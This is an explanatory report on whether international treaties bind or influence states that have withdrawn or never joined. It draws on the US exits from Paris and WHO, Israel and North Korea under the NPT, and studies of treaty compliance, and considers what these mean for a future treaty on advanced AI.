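# Do international treaties constrain states that have withdrawn or never joined? Evidence from climate, health and nuclear agreements, and what it means for a treaty on advanced AI

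## How states join treaties, leave them and stay outside

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It generally binds only the states that consent to it, but many treaties deal with problems that their members cannot solve among themselves. Greenhouse gases from any country warm the same atmosphere, an outbreak that one government hides can spread to every other country, and a state that builds nuclear weapons alarms its neighbours even if it never promised not to build them. A treaty on advanced AI would face the same problem if a state with the chips and engineers to build such systems stayed out, or joined and then left.

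Whether a treaty constrains a state that has withdrawn or never joined is both a legal and a behavioural question. The legal question is whether the state has any obligation under the treaty, or under another rule with the same content. The behavioural question is whether the state acts differently because the treaty exists. The answers can differ. A government with no legal duty may hold back because its suppliers have joined the treaty and will not sell to it otherwise, while a government with a clear duty may ignore it without penalty. Lawyers can often answer the legal question from documents. Answering the behavioural question requires a comparison with a counterfactual, a world nobody can observe in which the treaty never existed or the state made the other choice about joining.

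### Joining

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making and leaving treaties. It defines a party as a state that has consented to a treaty that is in force for that state. Any other state is a "third State", or non-party. Non-parties include states that never joined and former parties, which joined and later withdrew.

Joining a large treaty usually takes several steps. Negotiators settle the text, and governments then sign it. For most big treaties, signing does not yet commit a state to the contents, but it does legally require the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state formally consents to the treaty by ratifying it, which some states call acceptance or approval. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between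 signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty calls for. A state that joins a treaty others have already negotiated and signed does so by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait to become a party, because the treaty must first enter into force. The treaty's text sets the conditions for this, commonly that a fixed number of states have ratified it, and sometimes that they include states of a particular kind. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015, the United States submitted its acceptance on 3 September 2016, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. During those two months, the United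 States had consented to the agreement but was not yet a party.

### Leaving

Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. Under the Paris Agreement's clause, a party cannot give notice during its first three years, and the exit takes effect one year after the notice arrives. President Trump announced the first US exit in June 2017 but could not give notice until 4 November 2019, so the United States did not leave until November 2020. President Biden rejoined the agreement in February 2021. The new three-year period had ended by the time Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the second exit took only one year.

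In his order of 20 January 2025, Trump declared that the United States would treat its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement as effective as soon as it gave notice. But the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the agreement's official records as its depositary, gave the effective date as 27 January 2026 in the notice *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025).

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has a much shorter notice period of three months, but a departing state must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

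By default, the Vienna Convention bars states from leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that has this right must give at least twelve months' notice. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no withdrawal clause, so when the United States joined in 1948, Congress attached a condition that the country could leave on one year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year in full. WHO's members accepted that condition. The legal scholars Jean Galbraith and Laurence Helfer point out in *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (Just Security, 2026) that no other member has this right.

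A state can also rescind its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. Trump first gave WHO notice in 2020, and the Biden administration rescinded it before the one-year notice period ended. A notice period that long can therefore outlast the government that gave notice, which matters when drafters choose its length.

### Binding and non-binding agreements

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. A non-binding agreement is a political commitment, and a government that breaks it may annoy its partners but has not broken the law. A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. The United Nations guide gives two "declarations" as examples. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development was meant only to state aspirations, whereas the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. An agreement is binding if the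 parties intended to create legal rights and duties, which can be hard to establish, according to the guide.

A treaty can be fully binding without an enforcement mechanism, which is a provision that penalizes a breach, for example with sanctions or the loss of a vote. Many binding treaties have no such provision. A treaty can also bind its parties on some matters and leave others to their discretion, as the Paris Agreement does.

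### The three regimes

The Paris Agreement aims to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Each party writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. The agreement binds parties to submit these pledges and report on emissions, but it sets no mandatory targets or timetables for cutting emissions, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

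WHO is the United Nations' health agency. Its constitution is a treaty, and a state that accepts it gets a vote in the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, and must pay annual dues. The International Health Regulations, a separate set of rules, require states to detect and report outbreaks that could cross borders.

The NPT has been in force since March 1970 and divides its parties into two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) undertake to pursue disarmament. Under Article I, they also undertake not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). All other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

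### The four cases

| Case | What the state signed up to | When it left or refused | Notice required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Paris | Accepted the agreement in 2016 and again in 2021 | Left on 4 November 2020, rejoined on 19 February 2021, gave notice again on 27 January 2025 | One year, with no notice allowed in the first three years | Former party since 27 January 2026 |
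| United States and WHO | Accepted the constitution in 1948, with its own exit condition | Gave notice on 22 January 2025 | One year, with dues paid (the US condition; the constitution has no clause) | Disputed: out according to Washington, still a member according to WHO's former chief lawyer |
| Israel and the NPT | Nothing | Has stayed out since the treaty opened for signature in 1968 | None, since it never joined | Non-party |
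| North Korea and the NPT | Acceded in 1985 | Gave notice in March 1993, suspended it, then announced its exit in January 2003 | Three months, with reasons | Says the treaty does not bind it; the parties have not agreed on its status |

The US government announced on 22 January 2026 that it had completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), according to the federal health department's statement *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). But the country had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $280 million. An administration official said the United States had no obligation to pay before leaving, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*.

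Galbraith and Helfer read the 1948 condition the other way and conclude that the United States has not legally left WHO. The depositary's wording is also cautious. Its notice on Paris states that the exit "shall take effect", whereas the one on WHO, *C.N.68.2025.TREATIES-IX.1 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), has "would take effect". In May 2026 WHO's members agreed to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if the debt remains, which is how they treat a member in arrears. In Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026), Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's legal counsel, says that for WHO the United States is still a member until it pays. The United States may therefore be a party that behaves like a non-party.

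North Korea's status is unsettled too. Its UN envoy repeated in May 2026 that the NPT does not bind the country (Euronews, 2026). The other parties have never agreed on whether it really left, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. That is why the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea.

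### How a treaty can reach a state outside it

A channel of influence is a route by which a treaty affects a non-party. These are the main ones:

- Custom: states may follow a treaty's rule so generally, and regard it as law so widely, that it becomes customary international law and binds non-parties as well.
- Related treaties: a state that leaves one treaty may still belong to another on the same subject, as the United States will belong to the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of Paris, until 27 February 2027 under the notice *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).
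- Denied supplies: parties refuse to sell the non-party materials or equipment, or sell them only if it accepts inspections.
- Trade measures: parties tax or ban certain goods from non-parties, so that staying out costs their exporters money.
- Sanctions: governments restrict a particular state's trade and finance in response to what it has done, as they did after North Korea's nuclear tests.
- Lost benefits: the non-party gives up what members share, and US officials acknowledged in January 2026 that they had not finished working out how to deal with the loss of foreign disease data, The Independent reported.
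- A bargain with a party: a party offers aid, arms or diplomatic cover, and the non-party limits its conduct in return.
- Actors inside the state: companies and regional governments may keep to the treaty's aims when the national government will not, as California's governor promised to do in The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*.

Customary international law and related treaties can create legal duties. The other channels work mostly through incentives, so they can influence a government that denies it has any duty.

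### Why the cases differ in kind

These four cases do not provide equally strong evidence. The two US exits are only partly independent of each other, because they come from one superpower under one president, who sent the notices five days apart. They are also recent. Neither notice period ended before January 2026, and any effect on emissions or disease control will take longer than that to appear in data.

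The size of the departing state also matters, because much of the immediate cost of a superpower's exit can fall on those who stay. Few members have as much leverage over an organisation they are leaving as the United States had over WHO. It had been paying an average of $111 million a year in dues and roughly $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to the US health department. After the US announced its withdrawal, WHO cut its planned base budget by 21% and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, Health Policy Watch reported.

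Israel never joined the NPT, so it has no treaty promise to break and no withdrawal date that would allow a comparison of its conduct before and after. It would also have to give up far more than most states to join. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967, so Israel would have to enter as a non-nuclear state and give up the weapons that most observers believe it has. It has refused to join for more than half a century, under governments of different parties.

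North Korea was weak, isolated and in a dispute over inspections when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When it first gave notice in 1993, one of its two stated reasons was the IAEA's demand for a special inspection, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011). It has since carried out six nuclear tests and come under heavy international sanctions. Those sanctions are some evidence of how outside pressure can affect a poor country with few allies. They are much weaker evidence of how it would affect the United States or China, because it is hard to imagine a coalition willing and able to impose similar sanctions on either.

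None of these cases involves a middle-sized state with ordinary trade ties that simply decided to leave. Argentina comes closest. It sent WHO a withdrawal notice in 2025, although WHO's constitution gives it no right to leave. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly took note of the letter, said that Argentina's cooperation would always be welcome, and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

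## Working out which rules still bind a non-party

A state outside a treaty may still owe some of the treaty's duties, because the same duty can come from another source. The five things to check are the state's consent, its signature, the terms of its exit, customary international law and the decisions of the UN Security Council. It makes sense to check them in that order, because the early checks involve reading only a few documents, while showing that a rule is customary usually takes an argument.

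Most of the rules on consent, signature and exit are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which some states have not joined. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. Under Article 4, the convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them. That was January 1980 at the earliest, so it does not formally cover the NPT or WHO's constitution, which are both older. Lawyers still apply its main rules to both, because courts and governments, including the US government, treat many of those rules as customary law.

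### Step 1: Has the state consented in some other way?

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. But consent to an obligation is much harder to establish than consent to a right. A non-party takes on an obligation only if the parties intended the treaty to create it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35). For a right, the law presumes that a non-party agrees until it indicates otherwise (Article 36).

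A state that uses such a right must also meet the conditions attached to it, so drafters can use those conditions to bind non-parties. For example, a treaty could offer the use of a shared laboratory to any state that accepts inspections. A non-party that used the laboratory would then have to let the inspectors in.

A state outside one treaty can also be bound by a related treaty it has joined. The UN climate convention binds the United States until its exit takes effect. It obliges wealthier parties to publish inventories of their emissions and adopt policies to reduce them, as the Harvard legal scholar Sam Bookman explains in *The International Court of Justice’s Climate Opinion* (2025).

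### Step 2: Has it signed without ratifying?

A state that signs a treaty takes on a duty not to defeat its object and purpose (Article 18), but this does not require the state to carry out the treaty. Israel never signed the NPT, but it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it. A nuclear test would be the most obvious way to defeat the test-ban treaty's purpose, while keeping weapons Israel already had would not defeat it.

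A state can easily end the duty by declaring that it does not intend to become a party. The United States did this in 2002, when it wrote to the UN Secretary-General about the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. A signature therefore constrains a government only until it is willing to send such a letter. A state that has formally withdrawn from a treaty, as the United States has from Paris, has already made clear that it does not intend to be a party.

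### Step 3: Was the exit valid, and what survives it?

A state can leave a treaty only in the ways that the treaty or the Vienna Convention allows (Article 42). It must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty or the other parties allow it to leave only a part (Article 44). If the withdrawal is invalid, the state remains a party with all its obligations. It therefore matters whether the United States had to pay its WHO dues before leaving, and whether North Korea gave proper notice under the NPT.

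Under Article 70, a valid exit releases a state from further performance only from the date the exit takes effect. The state must therefore perform in full throughout the notice period, and obligations that arose before the exit survive it. A party that skipped a report due in 2025 does not cure the breach by leaving in 2026. By the same reasoning, the United States would still owe WHO its dues for 2024 and 2025 even if its withdrawal were valid. But to enforce such a liability, the claimant needs a court with jurisdiction over the state that left.

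The rule in Article 70 is only a default, so drafters can write duties that outlast a state's exit. Exits do not automatically end the treaty for the remaining parties, even if membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force (Article 55). A state that leaves also keeps any duty that international law imposes on it independently of the treaty (Article 43), which in practice usually means a duty under customary law.

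### Step 4: Does customary law impose the same duty?

The leading test for whether a treaty rule has become custom comes from a dispute over the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to set their boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, which draws a line equally far from the two coasts at every point. Because West Germany's coast curves inward, this would have left it with a small share. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf used equidistance where states had not agreed on a boundary and no special circumstances applied. West Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, and its neighbours argued that the rule bound it anyway as custom.

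The International Court of Justice (1969), the UN's main court, disagreed. It considered whether the convention had recorded an existing custom, turned an emerging practice into one, or created one afterwards. It ruled out the first two because the drafters had proposed equidistance with hesitation, partly as an experiment. The convention also let states opt out of the rule by making a reservation, which the Court would not expect of a general custom.

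For a treaty rule to become custom afterwards, the Court looked for the following:

- The rule must be capable of serving as a general rule of law.
- Participation in the treaty should be very widespread and representative, and include the states whose interests the rule specially affects.
- State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, again including those specially affected states.
- States must follow the practice in a way that shows they think the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*.

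The practice need not be old, so a recent treaty could in principle produce a custom within a few years, but proving that it has done so is harder. Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. More than half of the states involved, however, were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably applying it. The International Court of Justice found "not a shred of evidence" that the others felt legally obliged. The American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out in 1970 that the more states join a treaty, the fewer are left outside whose conduct could show that its rules are also custom.

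A state can also exempt itself from a new custom by objecting while the custom is still forming. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. In 1951 the Court held that a ten-mile limit on the width of enclosed bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, restated the rule in 2018. The state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states and maintain it. Objecting does not exempt a state from the few rules that allow no exceptions, such as the ban on genocide.

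### Why the NPT's ban probably does not bind Israel

The NPT does poorly on the 1969 test, although its near-universal membership is the best argument that custom forbids Israel to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty is an odd basis for a general rule because it forbids most of its parties to have nuclear weapons but recognises five that do. The parties' restraint shows only that they are keeping a treaty promise. Of the four states that have never joined (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan), the first three have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them, and are among the states that such a rule would affect most. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the Court said that no rules limit a state's level of armaments except those it has accepted.

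The Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons makes the argument harder still. The General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaty law nor custom contained a comprehensive and universal ban. No state had used the weapons for fifty years, but governments were deeply divided over whether this restraint was a legal duty, and some still relied on nuclear deterrence. The Assembly had repeatedly declared that using the weapons was illegal, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained. The Court did find, on its president's casting vote, that using the weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake.

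Nobody asked the Court about acquiring nuclear weapons, so the opinion does not directly settle Israel's position. But if customary law does not ban every use of nuclear weapons, it is difficult to show that it bans having them, and few lawyers hold that it does.

The judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously in 1996 that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. In 2014 the Marshall Islands argued that this duty had become customary law and filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel and North Korea. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, which had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, went ahead. The Court dismissed them in 2016 without deciding whether the duty binds states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

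### What the Court held about states outside the climate treaties

Custom is a much stronger argument on climate change, because customary law already contained a relevant rule. The 1996 opinion had recognised a general duty on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. In its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court applied that duty to greenhouse gases. The official text, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025), identifies customary duties to prevent significant harm to the climate system and other parts of the environment, and to cooperate with other states in protecting it.

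The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence, so a state is judged on how hard it tries, given its means. It needs laws and enforcement that cover private companies and aim at deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions. It should assess the climate effects of particularly significant projects, and it may have to consult other states before making policy changes that significantly affect collective efforts. Rich states must do more than poor ones. States don't have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts towards some form of collective action.

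In paragraph 315, the Court held that customary duties "are the same for all States", whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. If a party complies with the treaties fully and in good faith, that suggests, but does not guarantee, that it is substantially meeting its customary duties. A non-party that cooperates in an equivalent way may in certain instances be considered to meet them too. A non-party that does not cooperate in this way "has the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices meet its customary duties.

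A state that brings a case normally has to prove it, but if a court followed paragraph 315, a former party that had stopped cooperating would have to justify its own conduct. The Court did not apply this paragraph to any particular country, and it did not hold that a non-party must submit a nationally determined contribution. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement is no longer bound by its procedures, but it still has a vaguer duty to make serious efforts.

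The Court also gave the conduct of treaty parties more weight than it had in 1969. It held that their practice in carrying out the climate treaties helps to show what the customary duties require, so treaty standards can indirectly affect a non-party's duties. The two decisions are compatible, because in 1969 the Court was deciding whether a custom existed, whereas in 2025 it had already found one and was working out its content. The Court added that even decisions by the treaties' conferences may help set the standard of diligence. A state that leaves may therefore lose its say over standards that other governments later use to judge it.

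### The US objections and the 2026 resolution

In written pleadings in August 2024, the United States had asked the Court for a narrower reading. It argued that states' climate obligations lie "first and foremost" in the UN climate treaties, particularly Paris, and that the Court should interpret any other duty consistently with them. According to Bookman, several countries also relied on *lex specialis*, the principle that a specific rule takes priority over a general one. The Court replied that the principle applies only where rules conflict, and that these rules did not. If it had ruled the other way, a state could have escaped most of its climate duties just by leaving the treaties.

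An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body and does not bind any state. The Court's judgments bind only the states in the dispute, which must have accepted its jurisdiction. But if the Court has described custom correctly in an advisory opinion, the custom binds states regardless of the opinion. A government that rejects the duty has to argue that the Court got the law wrong, as the US government now does.

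On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution welcoming the opinion, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Liberia and Yemen voted against. The resolution, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (UN General Assembly, 2026), separates customary obligations from treaty obligations. One paragraph calls on all states to meet their obligations, including the duty to prevent harm, while another calls only on the parties to the Paris Agreement to meet their treaty obligations.

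Tammy Bruce, the deputy US representative, said the resolution asked states to comply with "so-called obligations" that rested on non-binding conclusions, and that such a broad rule would interfere with each state's right to manage its own energy policy. She called the duty to prevent cross-border harm to the climate "legally wrong", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion*. Saudi Arabia's representative said climate obligations come only from the climate treaties. Bruce also said the United States had opposed seeking the opinion, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Backs Landmark ICJ Climate Crisis Ruling Defying US and Petrostates*. But no country objected when the Assembly requested it by consensus in 2023, as Bookman notes.

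The State Department told US embassies that the resolution "could pose a major threat to U.S. industry", according to Ada Derana's *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*. This suggests Washington expected the non-binding resolution to have some effect, perhaps through lawsuits in national courts.

The follow-up has been modest so far. During the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, the Secretary-General is to report on ways to advance compliance, but "without implying any determination of responsibility". To win votes, Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that led the effort, had already dropped a proposed register of climate damage.

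General Assembly resolutions like this one do not bind states either, though they can be evidence of what states believe the law to be. The majority of 141 is good evidence, but weaker than its size alone would indicate. New Zealand voted in favour but said, in its Permanent Mission to the United Nations' *New Zealand explanation of vote on UN General Assembly resolution*, that the text did not fully reflect its legal position. Britain's representative, Archie Young, said in *The UK’s explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution* that Britain did not agree with all of the Court's conclusions. The eight opponents include some of the world's largest oil and gas producers, whose interests are specially affected by a duty to cut emissions.

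The United States would still struggle to claim that it is a persistent objector to the general duty to prevent cross-border harm. It relied on the same idea in the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, and won damages from Canada over fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. Its better argument is probably that the duty was never meant for greenhouse gases, which come from every country.

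### Step 5: Has the Security Council imposed a duty?

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. The Council can therefore bind a state to a rule it never accepted in a treaty, and under Article 103 that duty prevails over the state's other treaties. A resolution normally creates a duty when the Council "decides" that states "shall" do something, particularly under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace, but normally not when it "urges" or "calls upon" them to do it. In 1981, for example, the Council called upon Israel to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and few lawyers would read this as binding.

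Resolution 1540 is the main example of a rule that binds every state. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Under the resolution, states must not help non-state groups, such as terrorists, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws that bar these groups from acquiring such weapons, and control exports of related materials. These duties bind Israel, India and Pakistan as much as they bind any NPT party. But the resolution does not forbid governments from having their own nuclear weapons, and it does not change the rights and obligations of NPT parties.

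Some governments, including India's, complained that fifteen states were making law for everyone else. The Council can also impose obligations on a single state. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Council decided in Resolution 1718 that the country must abandon its nuclear weapons and act in line with the obligations of NPT parties, and it imposed sanctions. The dispute over whether North Korea ever left the treaty now matters much less legally, because the main duty also comes from the resolution.

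The Security Council cannot impose a duty on the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain against that state's will, because each can veto a resolution. It could not, for example, order the United States back into the Paris Agreement or WHO.

### The five steps applied to the four cases

| Check | United States and Paris | United States and WHO | Israel and the NPT | North Korea and the NPT |
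|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None to Paris since 27 January 2026; still bound by the UN climate convention until 27 February 2027 | Consented in 1948; whether that consent has ended is disputed | None | Consented in 1985; says it has left |
| Signature without ratification | No duty, since its withdrawal made its intention clear | Does not apply | Never signed the NPT; signed the test-ban treaty, so should not test | Does not apply |
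| Exit and what survives | Valid; still responsible for any earlier breach | Disputed because of unpaid dues; the debt survives either way | No exit | Disputed; still responsible for earlier breaches |
| Custom | Must prevent climate harm and cooperate, according to the Court; Washington denies this | Unsettled; no international court has ruled on a general duty to report outbreaks | Probably no ban on having weapons | Probably no ban, for the same reasons |
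| Security Council | No duty, and the US has a veto | No duty, and the US has a veto | Must control exports and keep weapons from non-state groups (Resolution 1540); no binding order to disarm | Same duties under Resolution 1540, plus an order to abandon its weapons (Resolution 1718) |

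## Estimating whether a treaty changed what a state did

States choose which treaties to join, and they tend to join those they already meant to obey and avoid the others. Because of this selection effect, a treaty's parties might well have behaved better than non-parties even without it, so comparing the two groups can't by itself show whether the treaty changed what a state did.

Exits raise the same problem, because a government often leaves a treaty when it no longer wants to do what the treaty requires. If its conduct then gets worse, the exit may have removed a constraint, or the government's change of mind may have caused both the exit and the worse conduct. A president who takes a country out of a climate agreement would probably have promoted oil and gas even if the country had stayed in.

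### Why high compliance proves little

In the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists found that states mostly comply with treaties, even though other states rarely punish breaches. They concluded that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that advice and negotiation work better than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected that conclusion.

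"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show that a treaty changed what they did.

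Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The later SALT II treaty allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Both governments could keep these promises without changing their plans much.

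A simple model of a trade treaty shows why depth matters. Two states each start with a 100% tariff and agree to cut it, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariff again for a while. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including how much states care about the future, but compliance with shallow treaties is still poor evidence of how states would treat a deep one, such as a treaty that stopped them building advanced AI they badly wanted.

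Depth is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty. The START treaty of 1991 cut the superpowers' accountable nuclear warheads by about 40%, which looks deep compared with Cold War plans. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and its successors might have made large cuts anyway. Downs and colleagues remark that nobody would measure NATO's effect by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

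### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Political scientists have debated this in detail using Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept the article promise not to restrict current-account payments, so people and companies can get foreign currency to pay for things like imports. Each IMF member decides when to accept it, so researchers can compare members that have accepted with those that have not.

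Among up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in about 26% of yearly observations, compared with about 76% for non-signatories. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences such as economic growth and still estimated that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) attributes much of this to selection. It compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. The sick would take it and the healthy would not, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the drug. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing.

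Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, cannot be measured directly. Von Stein used a model that estimates the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. If some states are more likely to sign than their measured characteristics would predict, and those same states are also less likely to restrict payments, the model attributes that overlap to selection rather than to signing.

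On this basis, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the standard estimate, depending on how long ago the state had last imposed restrictions. Signing still made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, but it made almost no difference from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mostly by screening, because the effort needed to qualify keeps out states that would not comply.

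Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagreed in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government may sign because it intends to comply, then face a crisis that tempts it to break its promise, but keep it because its reputation is at stake. They added that states may lift restrictions before signing because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty also caused part of that earlier change. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, pointing out that restrictions became somewhat more common again after signing, which is odd if governments were trying to build a reputation.

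Simmons and Hopkins also found that one of von Stein's variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes estimates from this kind of model unreliable. When they removed the model's correction for selection and kept the rest, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between 13 and 27 points came from other choices, especially how to account for the time since a state last had restrictions.

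For their own estimate they used matching, which pairs each state that signed with a similar one that did not. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year. They found good matches for only 42 to 47 of these. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43. Matching can account only for measured differences, so they included rough indicators of political will, such as whether a country had opened up to foreign capital.

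Both sides therefore find some constraint soon after a state lifts its restrictions or signs, and both accept that the treaty screens. They disagree about how large the effect is, and the confidence interval is too wide to settle this. Neither estimate shows what happens when a state leaves, because states cannot formally revoke an Article VIII commitment. But if von Stein is right, a treaty will do little to constrain a state whose reasons for joining have gone, as they usually have before a withdrawal.

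### What a review of 224 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), for which Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for every study that had quantified a treaty's effects. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that it took ten years and that the team found 224 studies among 24,096 records from 11 databases. The team then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

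Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but the team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. This does not show that all those treaties failed. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, says that many either have not worked or lack the rigorous studies needed to show that they have. The titles of both publications overstate that evidence.

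Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including more child labour, while one of the largest reductions in child labour was associated with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is, because the treaty attracts some of the states least likely to comply.

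The team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement mechanisms were linked to better results. This fits the argument that deep cooperation needs penalties, but the same pattern could appear if states accept penalties only in treaties they expect to keep. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to satisfy more governments.

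Studies found larger effects when they measured from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues take this as a sign that treaties work mainly through socialisation, as governments negotiate and come to share expectations about proper conduct. If they are right, a treaty could influence even states that sign but never ratify it. But the larger effects could also appear if the treaty did nothing. In von Stein's data, conduct began to change years before states made the commitment, and measuring from signature captures more of a change already under way.

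The review's main weakness is that it pools very different things. The team had published its plan in advance in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016). It intended to combine different treaties, countries and outcomes liberally, expected the results to vary substantially, and planned to look for the reasons afterwards. But an average over carbon emissions, child labour and armed conflict may not describe any of them well. Public-health researchers raise a similar concern in *Different scientific approaches are needed to generate stronger evidence for population health* about taxes on sugary drinks, which are far more alike than treaties are. They argue that pooling covers only the outcomes that studies share and can miss important local factors.

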